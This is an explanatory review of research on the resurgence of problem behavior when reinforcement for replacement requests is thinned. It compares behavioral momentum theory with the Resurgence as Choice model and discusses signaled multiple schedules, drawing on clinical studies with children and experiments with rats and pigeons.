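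The strongest clinical case comes from *Effects of signaled and unsignaled alternative reinforcement on persistence and relapse* (Nevin, Mace and colleagues, 2016). Nevin was one of the theory's founders, and Shahan, another member of the team, had co-written the equation. The team treated four boys aged 8 to 14 with severe problem behavior. Each boy worked with two therapists in different colored shirts. The therapists rewarded problem behavior equally often in baseline, but in treatment one rewarded requests four times as often as the other. A countdown timer sounded when a request would be rewarded, so the boys did not have to keep asking in vain.

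Problem behavior stayed low for most of treatment at both rates of reward. When the therapists stopped rewarding requests, it usually rose more with the therapist who had rewarded them at the higher rate. Jose's problem behavior averaged 1.55 times baseline with that therapist and 0.66 times baseline with the other. Norman's averaged 3.24 and 1.00 times baseline. In three tests, Jeremy showed almost no problem behavior in the first, more with the higher-rate therapist in the second (0.33 against 0.07), and more with the lower-rate therapist in the third (0.39 against 0.20). George showed no measurable resurgence with either therapist. A change in Jeremy's medication makes his first test harder to interpret, and Norman also had to refrain from problem behavior to earn his reward.

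The boys' requests also tended to last longer with the therapist who rewarded them less often. This is desirable in treatment but hard to reconcile with the theory, which predicts that more frequent reward should make requests more persistent too. Nevin and colleagues suggest that a signal predicts reward more strongly when rewards are far apart. They propose infrequent, signaled reward as a possible best practice.

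*Resurgence of destructive behavior following differential rates of alternative reinforcement* (Helvey, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) is the study of replacement reward that Mitteer and colleagues later pooled, and only one of its three children benefited. Its variable-interval schedules limited how often a request could earn reward. The timers in Nevin's study may explain some of the difference in results, but both studies had so few children that chance could also explain it. Neither study gives clinicians a strong reason to avoid starting with dense reward. A lean start can still be useful because it may bring the child to a manageable schedule sooner.

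### Where the theory fails

Nevin and colleagues also reported results from pigeons that the theory cannot easily explain. Seven birds pecked a key for food, which came at a high rate in one part of the experiment and at a low rate in another. After the high-rate baseline, six of the seven showed more resurgence when the replacement response had earned rich reward, as predicted. After the low-rate baseline, only two did. Resurgence was also greater overall after the low-rate baseline, which contradicts the assumption behind the recommendation for lean baseline reward. When the team repeated the low-rate condition with signaled reward, all four birds showed more resurgence after rich reward, though the difference was small for one. But the equation has no term for whether reward is signaled.

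*Behavioral momentum theory fails to account for the effects of reinforcement rate* (Craig and Shahan, 2016) directly tested the theory's predictions about reward rate in rats. Among rats with no replacement reward, those with a richer baseline gave up pressing the lever sooner, although the theory predicts that they would persist longer. Only rats that had earned replacement reward at a high rate showed resurgence, an increase in pressing in the final phase. Yet they pressed no more in that phase than rats that had earned it at a low rate, because the low-rate group had pressed more during treatment.

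These results cast doubt on the theory's central assumption that reward for the replacement strengthens the old behavior. A child who has been getting the tablet every minute loses more when it stops than a child who got it every five minutes. That larger loss could explain why resurgence is greater after rich reward, even if the reward did not strengthen hitting. Trask and colleagues offer a related explanation, that the rats learn to stop pressing in a context where food is arriving, and the context changes when the food ends. Lean reward, in their view, makes that change less noticeable.

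Gradual thinning raises a different problem, because the equation has a single value for replacement reward, Ra, and thinning changes that value repeatedly. The original model uses the rate just before the test. One lean session at the end would then cancel the strengthening effect of any number of rich sessions before it, which makes little sense if reward builds up persistence over time. Sweeney and Shahan later suggested using the average rate across treatment instead. But then an animal moved from rich reward to lean should be just as prone to resurgence as one moved from lean to rich, even though the animal moved to rich reward loses much more when treatment ends.

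Schepers and Bouton tested these alternatives with rats. Over eight sessions, one group went from food about every 10 seconds to food about every 20 minutes. Another group had the same schedules in the opposite order, and a comparison group stayed on the richest schedule throughout. Thinning eliminated resurgence, while the reverse order only reduced it. These results fit neither version of the model. The reverse group had less resurgence than the comparison group even though both ended on the richest schedule, so the last rate can't be all that matters. The average rate can't be either, because the two changing schedules had the same average but different effects.

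The equation also leaves out the type of reward. Bouton and Trask trained rats to press a lever for one type of food pellet, then rewarded a replacement response with another type. In the test, rats that received free pellets of the second type at the same rate as before showed no resurgence. Rats that received the first type at that rate showed as much resurgence as rats that received nothing. According to the momentum model, either type at that rate should have suppressed lever pressing. The original pellets could also have caused reinstatement, so the experiment does not establish what causes resurgence, but the rate of reward alone cannot explain the result.

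Mitteer and colleagues conclude that momentum theory is an imperfect guide to treatment and recommend that researchers turn to the choice model, which attributes resurgence to changes in the relative values of the old and new behavior. But this model also predicts less resurgence after longer treatment, so it too has difficulty explaining the inconsistent results for duration.

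## How does the choice model explain and predict resurgence?

The choice model treats hitting and handing over the card as two options, and a child who starts getting less for one of them partly returns to the other. The model does not assume that reward for the card makes hitting stronger. Timothy Shahan and Andrew Craig, whose rat experiments had produced evidence against momentum theory, proposed it in 2017 and called it Resurgence as Choice.

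### The matching law

The model builds on a regularity that Richard Herrnstein reported in 1961. Pigeons could peck either of two keys, each of which produced food on its own variable-interval schedule. The birds divided their pecks in about the same proportion as the keys supplied food, so a key that supplied two-thirds of the food got about two-thirds of the pecks. This is the matching law:

B1/(B1 + B2) = R1/(R1 + R2)

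B1 and B2 are the rates of the two behaviors, and R1 and R2 are the rates of reinforcement they earn. Suppose using the card earns the tablet 15 times an hour, and hitting still earns it 5 times an hour because tired parents sometimes give in. The law predicts that a quarter of the child's responses will be hits.

Baum and Rachlin extended the law in 1969 to reinforcers that differ in more than rate. They proposed that behavior follows the relative value of the options, where value is the rate of reward multiplied by its amount, its immediacy and any other quality that matters to the animal. Doubling how long the child gets the tablet each time should therefore have much the same effect as doubling how often the child gets it.

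Greer and Shahan, who presented the choice model to clinicians in 2019, note that researchers have long used the matching law to explain why replacement treatments succeed. When hitting earns nothing and the card earns a lot, the law predicts that the child will mostly use the card. But it cannot explain resurgence as it stands, because neither response earns anything in the test and the right-hand side of the equation becomes zero divided by zero. The child's behavior in the test must therefore depend on something carried over from earlier sessions.

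### How past sessions add up

Shahan and Craig took the missing piece from research on foraging. Devenport and Devenport had studied how chipmunks and ground squirrels choose between feeding sites, and described the animals as averaging their past experience of each site, with more weight on recent visits. In the choice model, the weight of a past session is:

w = (1/t^c) / (sum of 1/t^c over all the sessions)

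- t is how long ago the session was. The most recent session has t = 1, the one before it t = 2, and so on.
- c sets how steeply the weights fall with time. It equals λr + 1, where r is the average rate of reinforcement that the response has earned across sessions, and λ (lambda) is a number that researchers estimate from the data.

Dividing by the sum makes the weights add up to 1. The value of a response, V, is then a weighted average of what it has earned:

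V = sum of w × R over all the sessions

The model calculates one value for the old behavior (VT, for "target") and one for the replacement (VAlt, for "alternative"). R is the reinforcement rate for the given response in each session. Several of these letters have different meanings in the momentum equation.

Because r is part of the exponent, a richly rewarded response loses value faster when its reward stops. A response that is rewarded for three sessions and then unrewarded for one keeps 52% of its value with c = 1, but only 30% with c = 2. This agrees with Craig and Shahan's finding that rats with a richer baseline stopped pressing sooner, which momentum theory could not explain.

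The weights of recent sessions also fall faster than those of distant ones. When one more session passes, the weight of the latest session drops from 1 to 1/2 (before division by the sum), while that of a session ten back drops only from 1/10 to 1/11. Resurgence occurs in the model because the replacement behavior was rewarded in recent sessions, whose weights fall quickly, while the old behavior was rewarded in distant sessions, whose weights are already small and fall slowly.

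### A worked example

The simplest case sets c to 1 and leaves out the full model's additional terms. Hitting earns a child the tablet 60 times an hour for three sessions, and then only the card earns it, at the same rate, for three sessions of treatment.

At the end of treatment, the three card sessions have weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, which add up to 1.83. The three hitting sessions have weights of 1/4, 1/5 and 1/6, which add up to 0.62. Since both responses earned the reward at the same rate, hitting's share of the total value is 0.62/2.45, or 0.25. After one more session, every earlier session moves back a place. The table shows what happens if the card earns the tablet at the full rate in that session, at half the rate, or not at all.

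| | Value of hitting | Value of the card | Hitting's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of treatment | 15.1 | 44.9 | 0.25 |
| One more session, full reward | 11.8 | 48.2 | 0.20 |
| One more session, half the reward | 11.8 | 36.6 | 0.24 |
| One more session, no reward | 11.8 | 25.1 | 0.32 |

The value of hitting falls from 15.1 to 11.8 in all three cases because hitting has gone unrewarded for one more session. When the card stops earning the tablet, the card's value falls by more, so hitting gains share even though the child has learned nothing new in favor of hitting.

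Halving the reward brings hitting's share to 0.24, slightly lower than at the end of treatment, but full reward would have brought it to 0.20. The step therefore slows an improvement that was still under way. In this example, the reward could fall by 57% before hitting's share rose at all. A clinician who compares sessions before and after a step, as Briggs and colleagues did, would see no resurgence after halving the reward and might conclude that the step had done no harm.

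The same weights also produce spontaneous recovery if t counts days instead of sessions. If the last treatment session was three days ago instead of one, the card's weights are 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5, hitting's are 1/6, 1/7 and 1/8, and hitting's share is 0.36 instead of 0.25. A weekend off brings the ages of the two histories proportionally closer, which increases the older one's share. Applications of the model to resurgence usually count sessions, so they leave this effect out.

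### From shares to rates

Shares alone cannot describe a whole test. If the card goes on earning nothing, hitting's share rises to 0.36 in the second session and 0.38 in the third, and creeps toward one-half. Real children eventually stop doing both. Shahan and Craig therefore calculated response rates with an additional term for arousal:

BT = k·VT / (VT + VAlt + 1/A)

- BT is the rate of the old behavior, in responses a minute.
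- k converts values into response rates, and is the highest rate the equation allows.
- A is the invigorating effect of reward. It equals a(VT + VAlt), where a is another number that researchers estimate from the data.

When a setting has recently supplied a lot of reward, A is large and 1/A is small, so the child spends nearly all of the session on one response or the other. As reward disappears, A shrinks and 1/A grows, and the child spends less time on both responses and more on other behavior.

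With k = 10 and a = 0.005 (chosen only for illustration), the child in the example hits 9.5 times a minute in baseline and 2.4 times a minute at the end of treatment. In the five sessions after the card stops working, the rates are 2.8, 2.8, 2.6, 2.4 and 2.1. Researchers see the same rise and slow decline in the three-phase test.

Hitting is still at a quarter of baseline when this treatment ends, which no clinic would accept. Hitting remains that frequent partly because the treatment is so short and partly because c = 1 gives recent sessions too little weight. With c = 2 for both responses, hitting's share would be 0.09 at the end of treatment and nearly double, to 0.17, when the reward stopped.

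### What the 2020 experiment changed

Shahan, Browning and Nall tested the model in 2020 with rats that received different lengths of treatment. Longer treatment led to less resurgence. The effect was small but reliable, and the model had predicted its direction.

However, the model failed in two respects. Rats whose replacement reward was available in only some treatment sessions showed less resurgence than rats that could always earn it. The 2017 equations imply the opposite, since every session without reward lowers the value of the replacement behavior. The equations also described the two responses poorly together, because parameter values that fit the old response did not fit the new one.

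The revised model, Resurgence as Choice in Context, adds the idea that reward also works as a signal. While the card earns the tablet, a child can learn that hitting doesn't. A child who has been through periods when the card earned nothing can learn that hitting earned nothing then either. Bouton's group had already proposed that animals learn about the presence and absence of reward as contexts, and the revision puts part of that proposal into numbers. Shahan, Hiltz and colleagues (2025), in *Contingency discrimination training and resurgence*, give the current equations:

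BT = k·VT / (VT + d1·VAlt + d0/A)

BAlt = k·d1·VAlt / (VT + d1·VAlt + d0/A)

- BAlt is the rate of the replacement response.
- d1 is the effect of replacement reward as a signal that the old behavior earns nothing. A larger d1 shifts behavior toward the replacement.
- d0 is the effect of the absence of replacement reward as a signal that neither response earns anything. A larger d0 shifts behavior away from both.

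Both effects grow with experience:

d1 = dm(1 − e^(−xon)) and d0 = dm(1 − e^(−xoff))

Here dm is the highest value either effect can reach, e is the mathematical constant (about 2.718), and xon and xoff count the sessions with and without replacement reward. Learning is fast at first, with each effect reaching 63% of its maximum after one session and 95% after three.

In the worked example, a d1 of 3 alone would reduce hitting at the end of treatment from 2.4 to 1.0 a minute. A d0 of 3 alone would reduce hitting in the first session without reward from 2.8 to 2.2 a minute. A child whose card has always worked has had no chance to build up d0 before the card first fails, so the model predicts that practice without reward will help.

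### What the model predicts

The model's predictions about which of two arrangements will bring back more of the old behavior mostly follow from the form of its equations, though some can fail when overall reward is so low that the arousal term dominates. Its numerical predictions, such as how many hits a minute to expect, also depend on the estimates of k, a, λ and dm.

**Step size.** A larger downshift (a single reduction in the reward for the replacement) should cause more resurgence. If the card in the example keeps 75%, 50%, 25% or none of its reward, hitting's share in the next session is 0.22, 0.24, 0.28 or 0.32, respectively. Removing the last quarter of the reward adds about twice as much to hitting's share as removing the first. The model firmly predicts this order, but the exact shares depend on c and the signal terms.

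**Amount and quality.** A larger or better replacement reward should suppress the old behavior more during treatment, and losing that reward should cause a larger proportional increase in the old behavior. In the next table, the card's reward is worth a quarter as much as, the same as, or four times as much as the original reward for hitting. The calculation is the same whether the rewards differ in how often the child gets the tablet, how long the child keeps it, or how good the games are.

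| Worth of the replacement reward | Hits a minute, end of treatment | Hits a minute, first session without reward | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 4.5 | 4.0 | −9% |
| The same | 2.4 | 2.8 | +17% |
| Four times | 0.8 | 1.0 | +34% |

The child given the poorest reward shows no resurgence, because hitting does not increase when the reward stops. But that child hits the most in both sessions. Craig and Shahan's rats on lean replacement reward showed a similar pattern. Shahan and colleagues conclude that lean or small rewards limit the increase only by suppressing the old behavior less well in the first place. A smaller increase from a higher starting point is therefore no improvement for a clinician who cares about the total number of injuries.

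Longer treatment should reduce resurgence, and a longer history of reward for the old behavior should increase it. The next table gives hitting's share in the first session without reward for a child whose hitting was rewarded in 3 earlier sessions and a child whose hitting was rewarded in 20.

| Treatment sessions | After 3 sessions of rewarded hitting | After 20 sessions of rewarded hitting |
|---|---|---|
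| 3 | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 0.17 | 0.45 |
| 12 | 0.08 | 0.29 |

For the child with the longer history, increasing treatment from three sessions to six lowers the share by 0.16. Lowering it by another 0.16 takes six more sessions, so each extra session helps less than the one before.

The simplified weights make duration look more useful than it has proved to be. Shahan and colleagues consider the reduction they found in rats too small to matter in a clinic. The mixed results from children are consistent with a small effect, but the studies included so few children that they could hardly distinguish a small effect from none.

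### Tests of reward size and quality

The model's predictions about reward amount have held up well in rats. In the first experiment in *Resurgence and alternative-reinforcer magnitude*, by Craig, Browning and colleagues, rats pressed a lever for one food pellet at a time, and a replacement response then earned either five pellets or one. The larger reward eliminated lever pressing faster, but more lever pressing returned when that reward stopped.

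In their second experiment, rats that had been earning six pellets for the replacement behavior now got three, one or none. The drop to three caused no resurgence, much as halving the reward does in the worked example. The drop to one caused as much resurgence as the complete loss, whereas the model predicts somewhat less. The simplified version gives shares of 0.29 for one pellet and 0.32 for none, a difference that a rat experiment could easily miss.

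People show the same order when the rate of reward varies. *Effects of Differential Rates of Alternative Reinforcement on Resurgence of Human Behavior* (Smith, Smith and colleagues, 2017) compared groups whose replacement response earned a reward about every second, about every three seconds, or never. The richest schedule suppressed the old response most, and the most resurgence followed when that schedule ended. The group that never earned a replacement reward showed no resurgence.

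*A Quantitative Analysis of Resurgence Following Downshifts in Alternative-Reinforcer Magnitude* (Ritchey, 2021) tested both the amounts of resurgence the revised model predicts and their ranking across conditions. People recruited online pressed on-screen buttons for points, and then the replacement button began to earn fewer points. They returned to the old button, and pressed it more after larger reductions, as the model predicts. But when a small reward remained, the model consistently predicted too little resurgence at first and too much later. In a second experiment, people who had alternated between high and low point gains in treatment showed as much resurgence as those who had not, which also contradicted the model.

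If problem behavior rises briefly and steeply when the model predicted a low, long rise, a clinician relying on the model would still rank two plans correctly but would misjudge how much protective equipment to have ready on the first day.

### Three children and two buttons

In 2024, Shahan's laboratory reported that rats resurged more after losing a better kind of food. In *The Effects of Quality of Reinforcement on the Resurgence of Responding*, Romani (2025) tested whether the same was true of people, working with three children who had developmental disabilities.

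Romani first measured how hard each child would work for a favorite item and for a less preferred one. The number of button presses needed to earn 20 seconds with the item rose in steps from 1 to 500. Diego, 14, kept pressing for YouTube videos until the requirement reached 500, but for Lego only until it reached 50. Daniel, 8, stopped at 100 for videos and at 20 for puzzles. Tilly, 9, stopped at 100 for coloring and at 10 for toy dinosaurs.

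Each child then went through the three-phase test twice, once with each item. One button stood for problem behavior and another for a request. Presses on each earned the item on the same schedule, about every 30 seconds, so the rate of reward stayed constant. The table shows the average number of presses a minute on the old button during treatment and after all reward stopped.

| Child | Better item, treatment | Better item, no reward | Poorer item, treatment | Poorer item, no reward |
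|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diego | 0.2 | 42.2 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| Daniel | 2.0 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Tilly | 8.2 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 4.5 |

Romani reports more resurgence with the better item in all three children. The difference is clear for Diego and Daniel. Tilly's averages don't show it, perhaps because her treatment average includes early sessions when she was still giving up the old button. As a proportion of baseline, her presses without reward averaged 0.46 with the better item and 0.37 with the poorer one, a small difference for one child.

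The result is also hard to use as a test of the choice model because the better item rewarded both buttons, the old one in the first phase and the new one in the second. Multiplying both values by the same number leaves their shares unchanged, so only the arousal term can produce a difference. In the worked example, making both rewards four times as valuable would raise hitting in the first session without reward from 2.8 to 3.2 a minute. This change is in the right direction but much smaller than Diego's, who went from almost no presses to 42 a minute.

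Diego's rate was also about three times his baseline. The choice model cannot easily explain a rate far above baseline, because the old behavior has all of the value during baseline and only part of it afterward. Its equations permit such an increase only if the baseline reward was too sparse to invigorate the child much. But such rates do occur in treatment, as Norman's did in the study by Nevin and colleagues.

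Clinical evidence on reward quality suggests the opposite. Weinsztok and DeLeon (2022) compared autistic children's behavior when the replacement earned a better reward than problem behavior did and when both earned the same poor reward. The better reward was associated with less resurgence as the researchers made the treatment less and less reliable. Romani suggests that the difference may come from how the schedules were arranged, since both responses could earn rewards at the same time.

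The choice model offers another possible reason. In the earlier table, the child with the richest replacement reward has the largest proportional increase in hitting when the reward stops, but also the fewest hits. The richer reward will therefore look better in a study that compares how much children hit, but may not in one that compares how much their hitting rises. It also keeps some of its value if the card fails only some of the time. These are reasons for a family to let the card earn something the child really wants, as long as the card will keep earning it at least occasionally.

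### Extinction bursts

Diego pressed the replacement button more often when its reward stopped, which the choice model does not predict. His rate rose from 22 presses a minute to 61 when the better item stopped, and from 23 to 72 when the poorer one did. Daniel's rate also rose, though Tilly's fell. In the model, a response that loses its reward also loses value, so its rate should drop at once.

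These increases are extinction bursts. The Timothy Shahan Lab has developed what it describes as the first quantitative theory of them, using the same approach to choice. Recent papers call that approach the temporally weighted matching law because it combines matching with the weighting of past experience by time.

The theory starts from the premise that using a reinforcer takes time. A rat that is eating cannot press the lever, and a child who is playing on a tablet is not handing over a card. Reward therefore adds value to the response but also competes with it. When the reward stops, the competition ends immediately, but the response keeps much of its value for a few minutes. The response rate therefore rises, then declines as the value falls. The theory measures time in minutes instead of sessions to capture this pattern.

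This can explain why bursts are most common after very frequent reward, which takes up the most time, and why they are rare when another reward is available to compete for the child's attention. It does not easily explain Diego's data, because Romani paused the session clock whenever a child had the item, so time spent playing could not have lowered the rate during treatment. Some other process, such as frustration, may have contributed. The theory was partly meant to show how much can be explained without frustration, and it may not be able to explain Diego's data.

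### How much does a good fit show?

The 2017 model has three free parameters, k, a and λ, which researchers adjust until the curve fits the data as closely as possible. The revision adds dm, which can take a different value in each condition. In their 2025 experiment on practice without reward, Shahan and colleagues fitted five parameters to 205 data points and accounted for 94% of the variance.

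The model fits 205 points with only five parameters, but the percentage of variance it accounts for is a limited measure of how well it describes resurgence. The points are average response rates for five groups of rats over 21 sessions, for both responses where both were available. Most of them show how the old response declined during treatment, how the new one grew, and how both slowly faded afterward. Only five points, one for each group, give the old response's rate in the first session of the test, so a model could miss several of those and still account for most of the variance.

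The researchers also chose the parameters after seeing the results. They gave the rats with the most practice without reward a larger dm because that made the curve fit. The fit therefore shows that the equations can produce a curve of the right shape, but it doesn't show that they could have predicted the curve beforehand. A harder test would use parameters fixed from one experiment to predict the results of the next.

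Experiments with people have come closer to that kind of test, and the model's errors in them run in a consistent direction. Besides the mistimed resurgence in Ritchey's experiment, the revised model tended to predict too little of the old response and too much of the new one when researchers varied the reward rates for both. Random error would not produce this pattern, so the equations probably leave out something about how people respond to losing reward.

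Even so, the choice model has a better record than momentum theory on the questions that matter most for thinning. It accounts for the effect of a richer baseline, which momentum theory predicted in the wrong direction, and it applies as easily to a partial reduction in reward as to a complete one. Its sum includes a separate reward rate for each session, so it avoids the difficulties momentum theory had in representing a gradual schedule with a single value for the whole treatment.

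### Can a clinician use it for one child?

To forecast resurgence for one child, a clinician would need values for the model's parameters. The baseline rate of hitting gives a rough estimate of k. The others are harder to estimate, because a and λ can be inferred only from how behavior changes with reward, and d0 only from behavior when reward is absent. By the time the clinician has enough data, the reward reduction that the forecast was meant to cover has already happened. A clinician who instead uses values from rats or online volunteers must assume that a child with severe self-injury weighs past experience as they do.

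The child's history is also unknown. In the table on duration, hitting has a share of 0.17 after six sessions of treatment if 3 sessions of rewarded hitting came before, and 0.45 if 20 did. For a real child, the clinician could count only the sessions in the clinic or try to reconstruct the years at home from the parents' memories, and the two choices would give very different forecasts.

The equations also assume that everyone carries out the treatment correctly. They can include parents giving in by counting hitting as rewarded in that session, but only if someone knows how often it happens. They have no term for a change of setting, which can bring back problem behavior by itself.

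Using the model to compare two plans for the same child requires less information than predicting how much resurgence either will cause. The child's unknown history and the model's parameters are the same under both plans, so a clinician can expect a smaller reduction to cause less resurgence than a larger one. The model does not establish which plan is better overall, because smaller reductions take more steps to reach the same schedule, and problem behavior could return at each step.

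## How do signals of when reward is available help?

When a therapist makes the tablet less available, some of the child's requests go unrewarded. If this happens without warning, the child can't tell when asking will work, and each unrewarded request briefly recreates the conditions that bring problem behavior back. A multiple schedule separates the periods when requests are rewarded from the periods when they aren't, and gives each its own signal. For example, every request might earn the tablet while a green card is showing, and none while a red card is showing. Hitting earns nothing under either card, so problem behavior stays on extinction.

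Research papers call the green signal the SD, short for discriminative stimulus, and the red one the SΔ, or "S-delta". Clinicians fit the form of the signal to the setting. *A Retrospective Consecutive Controlled Case Series Analysis of the Assessment and Treatment* (2024) describes hospital treatments for running away in which therapists wore the card on a lanyard while walking with a child and put a red and green board on the table for seated activities. In *The Effect of Implementing a Systematic Schedule Thinning Strategy*, McQuinn (2025) used a laminated sheet that was solid red on one side and striped on the other.

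McQuinn also repeats a recommendation from Hanley and colleagues to use a made-up signal instead of something already in the child's surroundings. A parent on the phone will probably turn down a request, but not always, whereas a therapist can make sure that no request works while the red card is showing.

### From half the time to a fifth

Suppose the therapist alternates 60 seconds of green with 60 seconds of red, and reward is available only during green. Reward is then available for 50% of the session. If the therapist lengthens red to 240 seconds and keeps green at 60, reward is available for 60 ÷ (60 + 240), or 20%, of the session.

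| Green period | Red period | Time with reward available | Longest wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 60 seconds | 50% | 60 seconds | 15 seconds |
| 60 seconds | 120 seconds | 33% | 120 seconds | 40 seconds |
| 60 seconds | 180 seconds | 25% | 180 seconds | 68 seconds |
| 60 seconds | 240 seconds | 20% | 240 seconds | 96 seconds |

The average wait is calculated for a child who starts to want the tablet at a random moment. It equals the chance that the red card is showing multiplied by half the red period, which for the last row is 0.8 × 120 = 96 seconds.

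Over the whole sequence, the share of time when reward is available falls to two-fifths of its starting value, but the average wait grows more than sixfold. The late steps may therefore be harder on a child than one would expect from the percentages. Lengthening red from 180 to 240 seconds lowers availability by only five percentage points but adds a minute to the longest wait.

McQuinn's results fit this. Deborah, a five-year-old, ran away from adults because it got her toys. McQuinn counted any move of more than three feet from the therapist without permission as running away. Thinning with the two-sided sheet worked in two rooms, but as the period without reward grew, sessions in which she never ran off became harder to get. Never running off is a strict standard, and these results come from one child. How fast a therapist should lengthen the period without reward is a separate question.

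### Why the request survives

While the card is green, every request still earns the tablet, as it did at the start of treatment. The child only has to learn that requests don't earn it while the card is red. As the child learns this, requests become rare in the red periods, and the parents no longer face one every few seconds. The total supply of reward has fallen by more than half, but the replacement response is protected because the child now makes most requests when they will be rewarded.

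Making the child wait after each request gives no such protection. At first the child hands over the card and gets the tablet five seconds later, then the delay grows to thirty seconds and eventually to several minutes. As McQuinn recounts, Hanley and colleagues concluded that long delays weaken the connection between the request and the reward until the request is effectively on extinction. The child has then lost the replacement behavior but still wants the tablet.

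In 2001, Hanley, Iwata and Thompson compared three methods with one participant. As delays to reward grew longer, the participant stopped asking. Under a fixed-interval schedule, which rewards the first request after a set time, the participant asked far too often. Under a multiple schedule, the participant kept asking at a moderate, steady rate while the periods without reward grew longer.

### Signals or gradual steps?

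Thinning with cards combines signals with a gradual lengthening of the red period, and either could explain the good results. To isolate the effect of the signals, researchers use a mixed schedule, which has the same alternating periods but no cards.

Under a mixed schedule in which reward is available for 60 seconds and unavailable for 240, a child who asks at a steady pace will have four in five requests fail. A child with cards who asks only during green will have no failures, although reward is available for the same 20% of the time. Without cards, a request that has just worked suggests that the next one will too, but the child can find out when reward has come back only by making requests that fail until it does.

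Hanley and colleagues compared the two schedules with their other two participants and found that the signals made thinning easier. By the end of treatment, the schedule had reached one minute with reward available and four minutes without, and problem behavior was still low or absent.

In *A Component Analysis of Schedule Thinning During Functional Communication Training*, Betz, Fisher and colleagues (2013) first compared requests and problem behavior under mixed schedules, which have no signals, and multiple schedules, which do. They then switched directly from dense schedules, some with signals and some without, to a lean multiple schedule. The children kept making requests, problem behavior stayed low, and the overall rate of reward fell. In these cases, the signals were enough to make a lean schedule workable without gradual thinning.

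The children in this study had already learned to make requests and had spent time on a dense schedule before the switch, so a therapist can't assume that a child without that history will stay quiet for four minutes when given a red card. The green card also kept coming back on the lean schedule, so the result doesn't show what happens when requests stop working altogether.

Signals don't eliminate resurgence during ordinary thinning. Muething and colleagues, whose therapists all used multiple schedules, still found it at about 41% of steps. Their records contain no comparison group without signals, so the figure might have been higher without the cards. The meaning of the red card may also change slightly with each step. A child who has only seen it for one minute at a time has learned to expect green after a minute, but at the next step the wait is longer.

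### Tests of resurgence with children

Two clinical studies have tested whether a red card reduces resurgence when requests stop working for a whole session or more. Fuhrman, Fisher and Greer (2016), in *A preliminary investigation on improving functional communication training by mitigating resurgence*, gave two boys two treatments. In one, a green index card marked the periods when requests worked and a red card marked the periods when they didn't, and the therapists lengthened the red periods. To test for resurgence, they then kept the red card in view throughout and rewarded nothing. The other treatment was ordinary functional communication training without cards, followed by a test in which requests stopped working. The boys showed substantially less destructive behavior in the test with the red card.

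Browning and Shahan (2021), in *Examination of alternative-response discrimination training and resurgence in rats*, point out a problem with this comparison. Because the red periods had grown long, the boys earned fewer rewards in the treatment with cards. They therefore lost less reward when it stopped, and in laboratory experiments a smaller loss tends to reduce resurgence by itself. The treatment with cards also gave the boys a lot of practice at going without reward, which could have helped whether or not a card was showing.

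Fisher and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating resurgence of destructive behavior using the discriminative stimuli*, removed both problems. Four children with developmental disorders each learned the signals and went through thinning in one setting. The researchers then ran the full three-phase procedure in two new settings. In one, the signal for reward was present throughout treatment and the signal for no reward throughout the test phase. In the other, the children never saw a signal. Requests earned reward at the same rate in both settings, and because each child went through both, earlier practice without reward could not favor either one.

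Destructive behavior again resurged much less with the no-reward signal than without it, and requests also faded faster. A child who sees the red card apparently stops trying to get the tablet, whether by asking or by destructive behavior, which is what a parent who cannot provide the tablet would want. The green card made no reliable difference during treatment, although the researchers had expected it to make requests more persistent. This makes sense if every request was already being rewarded, because the children didn't need the card to know that requests worked.

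The 2020 study is much better evidence that the signal itself reduces resurgence. But the two studies included only six children in total, and Fisher was an author of both. Both studies also compared the red card only with no card. Browning and Shahan note that it is not very surprising that a child stays calm in a condition where requests have never worked. Neither study tested what happens when requests fail while the green card is showing, which is how many requests will fail at home, for example because of a dead battery.

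### Signals that failed with rats

Browning and Shahan tried to fill this gap with experiments on rats. In the first, five rats earned food by pressing one lever for 20 sessions. Over the next 25 sessions, pressing that lever earned nothing, and pressing a second lever earned food about every five seconds, but only while a particular one of two signals was on. One signal was a steady light and tone, the other was a flashing light and pulsing tone, and they alternated in periods that averaged about a minute. In the test, the signals kept alternating, but pressing the second lever no longer earned food during either.

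By the end of treatment, the rats had learned to tell the signals apart, pressing the second lever 73 times a minute during the reward signal and 22 during the no-reward signal. But in the first test session, pressing on the old lever rose during both signals, from 0.3 to 2.0 presses a minute during the reward signal and from 1.1 to 3.2 during the no-reward signal. It rose in the no-reward periods even though nothing had changed there, as neither lever had earned food in those periods since treatment began.

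A possible explanation is behavioral contrast, in which losing reward in one period increases behavior in another period whose rules haven't changed. If this also happens in children, a tablet that fails under the green card could bring back hitting under the red card too.

The second experiment tested whether alternating the signals caused this result. After the same training, 28 rats were split into four groups of seven. During the test, one group had the alternating signals again, one had only the reward signal, one had only the no-reward signal, as in the clinical studies, and one had no signal. The table gives presses per minute on the old lever. For the group tested without a signal, the treatment column gives the rate during each of the two signals used before the test.

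| Signal in the test | End of treatment | First test session |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating, during the reward signal | 0.3 | 4.1 |
| Alternating, during the no-reward signal | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Reward signal only | 0.8 | 3.3 |
| No-reward signal only | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| No signal | 0.7 and 3.3 | 4.9 |

During the test, the groups pressed the old lever at similar rates, and the differences between them were small enough to be chance. Pressing rose by about one press a minute in the group that had only the no-reward signal, which was not a statistically reliable change, and by two and a half in the group that had only the reward signal. The smaller increase is weak evidence that the no-reward signal works, because the rats were already pressing the old lever more during that signal before the test began. The same difficulty arose with lean reward for the replacement.

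The experiment had seven rats in a group and a lot of variation between them, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. It would have been less likely to miss an effect as large as the one in the clinic, so the conflict with the clinical results probably needs another explanation. Browning (2020), in *A Translational Examination of Alternative-Response Discrimination Training and Resurgence*, suspects that details of the training caused the conflict, and several of them differed between the experiment and the clinic.

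The rats' no-reward periods stayed at an average of one minute, and none was programmed to last more than 110 seconds. The test then kept the no-reward signal on for a session of at least half an hour, which was new to the rats. In both clinical studies, the therapists had lengthened the red periods during training, so a long red period was less new to the children.

The rats also never fully stopped pressing either lever during the no-reward signal. Their discrimination index, the share of second-lever presses made during the reward signal, averaged about 0.75 at the end of training. An index of 0.5 would mean that they ignored the signals, and 1.0 that they pressed the second lever only during the reward signal. In Browning's records of the first experiment, individual rats ranged from 0.58 to 0.85. A clinician would normally want problem behavior to be close to zero under the red card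 before lengthening the red period.

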